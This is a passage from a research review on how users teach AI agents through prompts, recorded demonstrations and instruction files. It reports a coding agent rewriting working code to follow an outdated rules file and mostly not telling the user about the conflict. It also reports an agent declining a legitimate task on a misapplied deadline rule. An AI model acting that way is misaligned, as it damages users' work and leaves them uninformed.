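Without such support, repeated revision may not help much. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people wrote and revised prompts that told a language model how to rate the sentiment of tweets. They had no answer key and judged each version by checking some of the model's ratings. After four or more rounds, only nine of them had improved the accuracy of the ratings.

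*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) proposes adding every mistake the user finds to a test set and running each new version of the prompt on the whole set. A user of the filter in the constructed example would then see at once if a sentence about hunting in the prompt had made the filter let a threat through. But some of the test cases are difficult ones that the software makes up, so a score on them is a poor measure of how the filter handles ordinary comments. A user who keeps revising the prompt to raise that score could also overfit it to the test set, as people did when they deleted words from a classifier while watching its score.

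People also have to remember that they can revise their instructions. In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), 15 users of the social network Bluesky, all but one of them academics, described the feeds they wanted and used the tool for a median of 11 days. Four put significant work into refining their feeds and found it worthwhile. Five made minimal edits to a feed that was already good enough. Six were disappointed and either stopped using their first feed or built another. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), several people describing 3D scenes to an AI system also started again, rewriting the whole prompt when small edits had no predictable effect.

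How often people revise depends heavily on where they have to do it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, studied 15 people who used written preferences to shape a feed of short YouTube videos over ten days. Seven had to open a separate page to change a preference, and together they made one refinement. One forgot that the system existed. The other eight received suggestions and questions within the feed and averaged 11.5 refinements each. Refining could be as simple as saying whether a video fit a preference, and the software then updated the written description.

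The eight also got feeds that matched their preferences better, with 49 percent of videos on topics they had asked for, compared with 20 percent. But it's doubtful that the refinements caused this. The system also searched for and watched matching videos in the background and inserted some directly into the feed. If refinements were steadily improving the feed, one would expect the system's advantage to grow over the sessions, but it was there from the start and didn't grow.

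### What a newer model would change

The size of the prompts' lead was measured with only one model and one setup. To keep waiting times short, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge ten comments at a time and asked it only once. They had tried asking several times and taking the majority answer, but people often had to wait more than five minutes. Current models follow instructions much better, so they would probably make fewer mistakes like removing "Jessica is the best". Keyword rules would gain almost nothing from a better model, so the gap may well be larger today.

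Researchers could check how much of the stall was due to GPT-4 by running the saved prompts on a newer model and scoring them on the same personal test sets. If the later prompts then did much better than the early ones, people's revisions had been sensible and GPT-4 had failed to follow them. This test would not show how people would have revised their prompts after seeing a better model's results.

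A new model may also change how people write prompts. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed about 140,000 chatbot conversations by 7,955 users from 2023 and 2024. People formed habits in how they phrased requests within a handful of conversations, then experimented again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The logs don't show that the new model caused this, and most of the requests were for single tasks, not filters. But the findings give some reason to expect that people who had given up on a prompt would try again with a better model.

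Other difficulties came more from missing context than from the model. Some participants wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the software never gave the model the video they were posted under. Puffin had the same limitation, and one creator's filter for personal attacks also caught two viewers insulting each other. Giving any model the video and the rest of the thread would help.

Compass used GPT-5.2 to write and update its descriptions, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the forgotten settings page either. A better model also can't follow a preference that its user can't express. One participant in El Malki and colleagues' study wanted a feed that matched their sense of humor and found it "pretty hard to do". Another kept seeing posts that they disliked but could not define, because the posts were not quite advertisements. Some asked to show the system example posts instead of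 describing them, much as people in the 15-minute experiment had pasted comments into their prompts.

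## Computer tasks recorded by users and turned into editable workflows

Office routines are hard to describe because people do them partly by habit. Someone who files an expense claim every month may leave out steps when writing instructions for an agent. Several recent systems instead record the person doing the task once, then turn the recording into a workflow, a series of written steps that an agent can follow and the person can read and change.

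### From recording to workflow

Mouse clicks alone make poor instructions, because a click recorded 812 pixels from the left edge of the screen may miss its target once the window has moved. The recorder described in *Work2Skill* (2026) therefore also saves video of the screen, keystrokes and, where the application provides them, the names of the controls, so the record can show a click on a button named "Submit". Withholding any one of the selected screenshots, the control names or the keystrokes lowered the agent's average score on 64 tasks by between 5 and 11 points out of 100.

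A model that can interpret images then describes each action. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) gives the model one picture from the moment of the action and another from just after it, to show what the person was aiming at and what changed. The model groups the actions into subtasks, each with a goal and a way to check that it is finished. It divided a 323-action recording of work on a simple video game into seven subtasks.

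The software also has to distinguish details that are part of the task from those specific to one recording. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models for this. When a user wants to reuse a workflow, the first model replaces specific values, such as product names and web addresses, with labeled blanks. The second fills the blanks from the user's new request. Someone who recorded themselves researching one phone can then ask for the same research about a different phone.

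ALLOY displays the workflow as a diagram of connected subtasks beside the web page. Work2Skill writes it as a text file called a skill, a format that coding agents also use. Both systems put the workflow in the agent's prompt, so editing it doesn't require retraining, unlike changing a robot arm's learned policy.

The agent also looks at the current screen and uses the workflow as a guide, rather than replaying the recording move by move as Halbert's SmallStar did. To keep their model from copying the workflow blindly, UI-Mate's developers included training examples in which the workflow partly or completely failed to match the screen, and the correct action was the one that fit the screen.

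### What one expense claim leaves open

Suppose Maria records herself claiming a taxi fare. She enters six values, and the recording doesn't show which of them should change next time.

| Recorded value | If it is fixed | If it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount: $24.50 | Every claim is for $24.50 | Use the total on the receipt |
| Receipt: taxi.pdf | Attach the same file | Attach the file for the new claim |
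| Month: March | Always enter March | Enter the month on the receipt, or the month of filing |
| Category: Travel | Always choose Travel | Choose according to what she bought |
| Cost center: 4410 | Her department pays for everything | Each project has its own number |
| Approver: Chen | Chen approves every claim | Chen approves claims under $100 |

Each of the six values could be fixed or variable, so 2⁶ = 64 combinations fit the recording equally well. If Maria also records a claim for a $60 train ticket in April, the amount, file and month change, which leaves 2³ = 8 combinations for the other three values. But the recordings still don't show where a new value should come from. For example, if she filed each claim in the month on its receipt, the software could enter either the filing month or the receipt month and match both recordings.

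A language model can fill many of these gaps from general knowledge. It can infer that the amount comes from the receipt, because expense claims work that way almost everywhere, but not that a different manager approves claims over $100 at Maria's company. Maria may not notice this gap when she reviews the workflow, because "Send the claim to Chen" was correct on the day she recorded it.

SmallStar's users had to settle such questions by hand, but later researchers let people explain while they demonstrated. In the 1990s, Maulsby and Witten studied people teaching an agent called Turvy to edit a bibliography. A hidden researcher played the agent, so people could show it an edit and tell it in ordinary speech what to look for in the text.

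Toby Li, who later worked on ALLOY, combined speech and demonstration in Sugilite, a working phone agent. If someone said "order a cappuccino" and then tapped "Cappuccino" in a coffee shop's app, Sugilite matched the spoken word to the menu item. It could then treat the drink as a variable and find the alternatives in the same menu. Maria could help such a system by saying "claim this taxi fare", but it could not learn the rule about approvers from that phrase.

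Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* advises people who record a task for Claude, its AI model, to say aloud why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. *How to create skills using screen recordings*, from the newsletter Verses Over Variables, describes a skill whose strongest sections came entirely from the author's narration. Those sections listed what the agent needed before starting and what it should check before publishing, none of which had appeared on the screen.

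Programs learned from narrated demonstrations still need correction. In a 2025 study with 20 participants, one round of correction raised the completeness of the learned program by 16.7 percent, but the gain in correctness was not statistically significant. This may be because people notice a missing step more easily than a wrong condition in a plausible-looking step.

### An agent that estimates its own certainty

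A teacher can also expose a wrong generalization by watching the agent try new cases. AI2T, which Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger presented in 2024, learns to guide students through problems step by step. A teacher demonstrates solutions, then marks the agent's attempts at further problems. After 20 to 30 minutes of this, AI2T can learn rules reliable enough for a tutoring program.

AI2T also estimates how certain it is about steps in unseen problems. In a user study, teachers could use this estimate to judge when the agent had practiced on enough varied problems. CueFlik's users had no comparable sign that they should stop training.

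Maria's expense claims show how such an estimate might work. After her two recordings, "Chen approves every claim" and "Chen approves claims under $100" both fit the evidence. Chen would approve a new $40 claim under either rule, so the agent can be fairly certain about it. Chen would approve a $310 hotel bill only under the first rule, so the agent should ask before submitting it. An agent that had considered only the first rule would be equally certain about both claims, and wrong about the hotel bill, so the estimate is reliable only if the agent considers a wide enough range of rules.

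This kind of teaching also suits tutoring better than office work. A math teacher can invent a new problem in seconds and knows the right answer, while Maria would need a way to try out claims without sending them to her manager.

### Demonstrating compared with prompting

Li and colleagues tested ALLOY with 12 people aged 20 to 24, nearly all of whom had used web agents. Each person did one task by demonstrating it, one by writing a prompt, and one by building a workflow by hand in the same diagram editor. They could keep trying until they were satisfied. The table shows how many were satisfied with their first attempt.

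| Task | Demonstration | Prompt | Workflow built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing posts for two social networks | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Planning a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Researching a change in visa policy | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

These results don't support the paper's conclusion that ALLOY outperformed both alternatives. Building a workflow by hand did slightly better than ALLOY, and with so few people none of the overall differences means much. The conclusion depends on ratings, especially for the two harder tasks. People who demonstrated those tasks rated the experience 6.13 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.00 for people who wrote prompts, and found it less demanding. Yet on the same two tasks, prompting satisfied six of eight people at the first attempt, while demonstration satisfied five.

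Participants may simply have found it more comfortable to demonstrate a task than to describe it. One said of prompting, "You have to tell it exactly what to do." That comfort is an advantage, especially for people who would otherwise give up on a long prompt. But the agents in the study ran on GPT-4.1, and current models would probably need less detailed prompts.

All 12 participants also adapted their recorded workflow to a similar task, such as a trip to another city, within two attempts. This is promising for reuse, but participants tried the similar tasks only with ALLOY. Someone with a good prompt for one trip might have succeeded just as easily by changing the city in the prompt.

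ALLOY updates its diagram while the user demonstrates, so the user could catch a misunderstanding early, but only two of the 12 people noticed the diagram changing. Most waited until they had finished demonstrating to make edits. Before running the workflow, they changed its structure, for example by letting two independent searches run at the same time. After running it, they corrected the instructions for individual steps, as one person did when the agent used the wrong departure details for a trip.

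### How far a recorded workflow carries over

It is difficult to judge whether an agent can reuse a workflow by having it repeat the recorded task, since it could succeed by copying every value. *Work2Skill* collected 350 recordings of people completing computer tasks and changed the task requirements for 64 of them, for instance by giving a flight booking a new destination, date and seat preference. Agents then attempted the changed tasks with skills written from the original recordings. For comparison, the study used two earlier methods, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, to turn the same recordings into written guidance.

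| Model | No recording | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial | Work2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 42.2% | 35.9% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 43.8% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 10.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The figures are the share of changed tasks that the agent completed in full. With Work2Skill, three of the models completed six more tasks out of 64, and the smallest completed four more. The two earlier methods started from the same recordings but made little difference to the larger models, so how the software writes up a demonstration matters a great deal.

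Work2Skill instructs the model that writes the skill to replace one-time values with descriptions and to keep rules about order and completion. Where the recording leaves something uncertain, the skill should include an on-screen check for the agent to make, or state the limitation. Nobody edited the skills, and the software didn't run them before the test. A user who knew the task might have improved them. Newer models would probably complete more of the tasks with or without a skill, but they would still lack information about a company's unwritten conventions.

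*UI-Mate* reports larger gains under easier conditions. On 33 office tasks, a single demonstration raised the share the agent fully completed from 17.2 to 35.4 percent. But each demonstration showed the exact task being tested, performed by a stronger agent. On another 30 tasks, demonstrations raised the average score from 40.3 to 65.8 but lowered the score on four. The developers suggest that the agent may have misapplied the demonstrated procedure or followed it when it conflicted with what was on the screen.

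For a harder test, the team recorded people doing 45 tasks that were similar to the test tasks but not the same, and has tried ten of them in a pilot. The demonstrations helped overall once they included the repeated part as many times as the new task required, but the results were still unstable. Maria's recording would pose the same problem if her next claim had five receipts, because she attached one file and nothing in the recording shows that the agent should repeat that step for each receipt.

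### Workflows from the agent's own attempts

An agent can also build a workflow without a recording of a person. In Liu, Sra and colleagues' *ReUseIt* (2026), the user describes a web task and the agent attempts it five times, then several variations of it five times each. The software compares the successes with the failures and writes a workflow with checks at the points where attempts went wrong.

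On one hotel site, an agent that was supposed to add adults to a booking pressed the plus sign beside "children". A check for that step could confirm that the number of adults is correct before the search begins. If it isn't, the check could include an instruction to find the right button. The user can also look at these checks instead of watching a replay of every click.

Even experienced users need this kind of help. In an early study by Liu and colleagues, six employees of a large company, all daily users of language models, each examined three failed tasks, with a recording of the agent's screen and the written plan it had followed. On average, they spent about 15 minutes finding the problems and another 15 writing guidance for the agent.

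ReUseIt's workflows raised the agent's success rate on fifteen tasks from 24.2 to 70.1 percent. Much of that gain may come from having any record of an earlier success. In a preliminary test on six tasks, a simple plan from an earlier run raised the rate from 27.9 to 68.1 percent, though the two results are hard to compare because the tasks differed. In a separate study, nine people completed web tasks more successfully with ReUseIt than with two other methods and gave the agent less guidance. The checks also helped them understand why the agent had failed.

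An agent that learns from repeated attempts does not need the user to demonstrate the task, and it encounters failures that a smooth demonstration would never contain. This works well for flight searches, which an agent can repeat without consequences. An agent that practiced on Maria's expenses would have to submit real claims, unless her company provided a test version of the system. It could also learn the wrong procedure, because a claim can go through even when it is assigned to the wrong cost center.

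### Finding mistakes in a finished task

Workflows can also help people check what an agent has already done. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts the log of a finished task into an editable diagram. The user can open each step to see its input and output. Twenty people who used agents at least weekly reviewed completed tasks, sometimes in an ordinary chat interface and sometimes with the diagram as well. Both versions included the prompt, a list of completed steps and the results.

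Every task contained a mistake, either in the prompt or in the agent's work. Participants had to decide whether the agent had completed the task successfully.

| What was wrong | Correct verdicts in chat | Correct verdicts with the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
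| The prompt left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All sessions | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The diagram helped most when the mistake affected the structure of the task. One participant noticed that it had branches for two lists of books but not for a third. The diagram helped less when the steps looked right but the agent had misjudged a fact. Maria's approver rule could also be hard to catch, because the step that sends the claim to Chen would look ordinary in the workflow.

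Checking only the final result worked badly. One participant using chat saw three résumés and three rows in the results, "so I assumed it worked". People who looked only at the output reached the right verdict in one of ten sessions, and the two who looked only at the workflow were both wrong. When people compared different sources, such as the prompt and the output, they reached the right verdict in 17 of 23 sessions. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the comparison itself may not explain the whole difference.

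Another weakness is that every task had gone wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the diagram also made people reject correct work. Some evidence suggests that it did more than make them suspicious. With the diagram, people remembered more of the agent's steps and answered 82 percent of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57 percent without it. Many of those who caught the structural mistakes also said the workflow had helped them notice.

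Participants then did a related task, either by editing the workflow or by writing a new prompt with the old one available. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 13 of 23 with a prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sessions with the workflow took slightly longer, 6 minutes 12 seconds versus 5 minutes 24 seconds.

Nine people preferred editing the workflow, six preferred editing the prompt, and five said it depended on the task. Small changes, such as adding one step, were easy to make in the diagram, but changes throughout a task were easier to describe in words. Only one of the six who preferred the prompt would still have done so if the old prompt had not been available, so the others apparently preferred it because they could revise something they already had.

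### Recording and revising in current products

Commercial agents began to offer recording in 2026. OpenAI added it on June 18 to the Mac app for Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, according to Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026). OpenAI's *Record & Replay* page gives filing an expense as one example. Codex watches the user do the task and then writes a skill that covers when to use it, what information it needs, what steps to follow and how to check the result.

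OpenAI asks users to tell Codex, before they start recording, which inputs might change. It also recommends refining the skill afterwards to include preferences that the recording can't show, such as naming conventions and decision points. Maria would first say that the amount and receipt change every time, then add the $100 limit for Chen after recording. The advice is sensible, but it relies on her remembering a rule that didn't affect the claim she recorded.

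Anthropic offers a similar feature in its Mac app, for recordings of up to about 10 minutes. Claude proposes a skill, which the user can save or dismiss. The skill's text is in a section that the user has to expand, so it is possible to save the skill without reading it. Users who read the text carefully should still test the skill. Verses Over Variables recommends trying it on a case that was not in the recording, and advises people to "treat every specific value as a suspect". Neither company's instructions include figures on how often recorded skills work.

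Revisions can also disappear when the software updates a workflow. Suppose Maria adds the $100 rule and later records another claim because her company has redesigned its expense form. If the software creates a new version from that recording alone, the new version won't include her rule, much as retraining can undo a weight a user set by hand.

The *UI-Mate* app keeps a user's edits separate from the model's text. This should let the software describe a recording again without losing Maria's rule, and let Maria change a step without destroying the original description. Keeping them separate doesn't resolve conflicts between the two. If the new form no longer has a field for the approver, the software has to determine whether her rule is obsolete or belongs somewhere else.

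When a new recording overlaps an existing skill, Anthropic's Claude proposes changes to that skill, which the user can apply or dismiss. This review protects Maria's rule only if she notices that the changes would remove it.

A user who wants to withdraw a demonstration may have to delete both the skill and the task where Claude reviewed the recording. Anthropic doesn't keep the video or audio, but it saves screenshots in the task, and deleting the task removes them. The skill is in a separate list and has its own delete option. If Maria deleted only the skill, the screenshots of her receipts would remain in the task. Claude could presumably still use the skill to file her next claim if she deleted only the task.

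## Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers were writing skills for coding agents before office workers could record them. Many also keep an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and change history. Unlike the teachers in most of the other cases, these users can program. But researchers have measured the effects of user-written rules more closely here than elsewhere, because they can test whether an agent solved a programming task and can see every edit to the rules in the repository.

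*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. The typical file is a few hundred words long. About three-quarters cover how to test the code, and many describe how the project is organized, but only about 15 percent mention security.

### How a rule reaches the agent

When a session starts, the agent's software copies the instruction file into the model's prompt. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code puts the file in a message before the user's task, with an introduction that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The project's code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file. A skill's name and description are in the prompt from the start, but the rest is added only if the agent opens the skill. An edit to an instruction file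 or a skill takes effect the next time the software loads the text.

A study that measures only how many tasks a coding agent solves can't show whether an instruction went unread, was ignored, or was followed but didn't help solve the task. Suppose a file contains the line "Run only the tests for the code you changed, because the full set takes 20 minutes." If the line is in a skill that the agent never opens, the agent won't read it. If the agent does read it, it may still run every test. If it follows the instruction, it may still write a faulty fix, which the programmer then gets sooner.

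### Rules that agents followed without solving more tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from popular projects that had no instruction files, so the researchers had models write them. They built the other set, CTXBENCH, from 138 tasks in 12 less popular projects whose developers had written their own files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed tests the agent had not seen. The table shows the share of CTXBENCH tasks each agent solved.

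| Model in the agent | No file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average and model-written files lowered it by about 2, but chance could explain either change (p = 0.21 and 0.37). The difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant (p = 0.038). On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files made almost no difference to success. Both kinds made the agents take more steps. Model-written files raised the cost per task by 20 percent on one set of tasks and 23 percent on the other, and developers' files raised it by up to 19 percent.

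The agents did act on the files. They used the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing advice from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell by 21 percent on CTXBENCH and 16 percent on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

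Much of the files' content was already elsewhere in the repository. Most included an overview of the code, but agents with an overview didn't find the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted all the other documentation and retested three of the agents. Model-written files now improved success by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files.

Success on hidden tests also captures only part of what these files are for. A programmer who writes "use uv" mainly wants the agent to use uv, and the tests don't check that. The files worked well when judged by whether agents followed such rules.

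*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 and also found that instruction files had no measurable effect on success. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times without the instruction file, three times with it in the prompt and three times with topic pages it could open when needed, for 288 scored runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53 percent of runs without the file and 56 percent with it. Codex succeeded in 59 percent without it and 57 percent with it.

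With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that the files have no effect. Khatri estimates that the experiment would miss even a 30-point difference about four times in ten, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take at least 120 tasks.

Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents had lacked skill in implementing the solution, not knowledge of the project. In one run, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token in advance but wrote code that retried after a failure. Whether this shows a lack of skill or of knowledge is debatable, since an instruction to refresh tokens in advance would have supplied the missing idea, but a general instruction file is unlikely to contain that advice. When Khatri reran this task and another that had nearly passed, neither agent did better with the project's real instruction file.

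One file, which warned that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This could be chance, since there were only a handful of tasks, but such a warning could plausibly help because an agent might otherwise learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

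### Why one study found that agents worked faster

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer saving in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without each project's instruction file. The file cut the median time from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens, the pieces of words a model reads and writes.

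Lulla and colleagues did not fully test whether the changes were correct and only checked 50 of them to confirm that Codex had made a real attempt, so their results don't conflict with the findings on success. The studies disagree about cost, partly because they counted different things. Output is a small share of the tokens an agent uses. The median total, which includes everything the agent read, was slightly higher with the file, at about 227,000 tokens compared with 224,000 without it.

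The choice of tasks and files may also matter. Lulla and colleagues used changes of at most 100 lines, and only instruction files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect that these descriptions saved agents some searching, since finding the right place can be much of the work in a small change. But Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that saving and didn't find it, even with Codex and a closely related model, so the two results remain hard to reconcile.

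Khatri suggests that studies disagree because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another, and a file can't change the second agent's outcome. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 were borderline for only one of them. This could explain the conflicting results about success, but not those about time.

Even when instruction files improve success, the specific rules may not be the reason. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which randomly picked rules helped about as much as rules people had chosen. Only explicit prohibitions helped on their own.

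### What one added rule changes

Comparing a whole file with no file mixes the effects of useful and useless rules. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, studied the effect of adding a single rule to a skill. They traced programmers' revisions of 3,159 skills and selected added rules that named a specific command, file or identifier. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that required the rule but didn't mention it. Other models then answered the request with either the old or the new version of the skill in the prompt.

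Across 16 open models, the new version raised the share of answers that followed the rule from 25 to 66 percent. The gain came mainly from rules that named something the old version had not mentioned. When the old version already included the name, compliance rose by only 8 percentage points.

Removing a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points, about three-quarters as much as adding one raised it. Removing one copy of a duplicated rule lowered compliance by only 12 points, presumably because another copy was still in the skill.

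Wang and colleagues then gave 80 tasks to four agents that could run commands and write files. They recorded whether each agent took the action the rule required. For three of the agents, people also judged whether the result was correct, without knowing which version the agent had used.

| Model in the agent | Took the action: old skill | Took the action: new skill | Correct result: old skill | Correct result: new skill |
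|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% | 39% | 49% |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% | not judged | not judged |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% | 60% | 65% |

On average, the new rule raised the share of runs that took the required action by 23 percentage points and the share with a correct result by 10. Obeying the rule therefore seemed to help, though Claude's gain in correct results could be due to chance.

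In these runs, the whole skill was in the prompt. When the agents had to open it themselves, the gain in required actions fell to 12 points. Claude opened the new version in 88 percent of runs, saw the added rule in 69 percent of those, and took the required action in 88 percent of the runs where it saw the rule. Together, these rates mean that Claude did all three in about 53 percent of runs. The same calculation gives about 39 percent for the larger Qwen model, mostly because it more often saw the rule without acting on it. Part of this loss came from the experiment's software, which cut out the middle of long files.

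The gains also apply only to tasks that need the rule, and most tasks don't. Wang and colleagues estimate that a rule is needed in about a quarter of later changes to the parts of a project it concerns. On that basis, the 23-point gain in required actions shrinks to about 6 points in ordinary work, and the 10-point gain in correct results would shrink to about 2.5. Khatri's study, with 17 tasks, was too small to detect an effect of that size, and even Gloaguen and colleagues' larger study could easily have missed it.

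Including a skill in the prompt raised the number of tokens an agent used per task by 50 percent on average, because the model reads the text again at every step. Revising the skill had no detectable effect on token use. For about one in five combinations of rule and model, adding the rule lengthened the prompt without detectably changing compliance. Some of these rules described things the models already did, and the models did not follow others.

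### Why the files keep growing

Rules that have no effect tend to stay in the file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that programmers update instruction files by making frequent, small additions. In a survey cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 78 percent of 99 practitioners said they had changed their rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition.

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. Rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file at once accounted for two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, growth rose from 2.8 percent per change before the rewrite to 4.8 percent after it.

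The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to programmers forgetting why they added the instruction. That explanation fit the data better than the alternative, that people remove bad rules early and the ones left are worth keeping.

Testing rules one at a time doesn't reliably show which are safe to delete, because two rules may prevent the same mistake, and removing only one of them may change nothing, as with the duplicate wrong labels in the earlier example. Testing every combination of the 39 instructions in the median file would take 2³⁹ trials, or about 550 billion.

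Chakrabarti's remedy is to record the reason for each rule in a comment that the agent following the rules never sees. In a simulation, language models tried to reconstruct hidden instructions by repeatedly revising a prompt after seeing which requirements it had failed to meet. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were about three times the size of the original instructions, while prompts with comments were only 1.4 percent larger. But both kinds of prompt met just 44 percent of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86 percent for the original instructions. People also might not write or use comments as consistently as the models did.

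Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried a more direct check by replaying the failure that had prompted a rule, with and without its fix. The case study recorded 118 failures over six weeks in one person's repository, which three AI tools used for job applications, language study and other personal tasks. The main instruction file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, until the owner added an automatic limit on its size. The rules then moved into skills and other files, and the total kept growing.

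Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five replayed tasks. In three of them, the old failure did not recur with or without the fix. Only one of those three tested removing a written rule, which told agents to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Sonnet did this in all three runs without the rule. Three runs are too few to show that the rule is obsolete, but the method is quick and inexpensive, as 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

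Sonnet declined the fifth task in all six runs because it followed another rule, which required agents to put off nonessential work when a deadline was near. The replay used old files with the current date, which made the deadlines in them look imminent.

### Following a file that is out of date

Many instruction files are never revised. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which programmers had never changed 73.8 percent of AI configuration files after first saving them. The code usually does change, so a file can end up requiring a convention the project has abandoned.

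Xu and Wu tested how agents handle this with 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require Python's print command for messages, while the code used a logging tool. Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. Half of the 320 runs included a sentence in the user's personal instruction file instructing the agent to follow the existing code where it differed from the documentation and to report any conflicts.

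| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file | 90.1% | not reported here |
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Runs in which Codex rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the added sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86 percent of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two runs. In the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

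Xu and Wu attribute their results to training that gives instructions priority over text that arrives through tools. This training protects agents from malicious commands hidden in web pages or files, but it also gives an outdated instruction priority over the project's code, which the agent reads through a tool. Adding an instruction that clearly stated which source to trust reversed the agents' choices. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the added instruction might have worked for other reasons.

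The sentence is a good fix when the file is out of date, as it was in every project in the experiment, but it could do harm when the code is out of date. A team that has just decided to switch from print to logging might put the new rule in its file before changing the code, and an agent with Xu and Wu's sentence would probably keep using print. The agent's report of the conflict would at least alert the programmer.

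### Turning rules into automatic checks

A programmer can also have software enforce a rule, so that compliance doesn't depend on the model. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to turn the rules in an instruction file into small programs. If the file forbids the command "npm run compile", for example, the tool blocks the command and shows the agent which rule it broke. Other checks look for forbidden patterns in the code or for files in the wrong folder.

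Sharma tested the tool on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, with instruction files that a model had compiled from each project's documentation and settings. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, worked with the file alone, with criticism from a second model, or with the automatic checks. It could respond to up to five rounds of criticism or results from the checks.

| | File alone | Criticism from a model | Automatic checks |
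|---|---|---|---|
| Final code with no detected violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The compliance figures favor the tool because its own checks decided what counted as a violation. The gain in solved tasks is better evidence because separate tests measured it, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). But the agent given only the file got no feedback, so part of the gain may come from the extra chances to revise that feedback gave the other agent.

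Following the rules was, by itself, at most weakly linked to success. Among runs with only the file, the agent solved 55 percent of tasks when it broke no rules and 49 percent when it broke at least one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Automatic checks can also misapply a rule. When Sharma had people review 384 violations the checks had flagged in existing code, about one in six was a false alarm. The tool is designed to apply ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three similar programs throughout the project, even if the programmer meant the rule for one folder. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, a check against a dangerous command blocked a harmless edit that only quoted the command, but missed the real command when it had an extra option.

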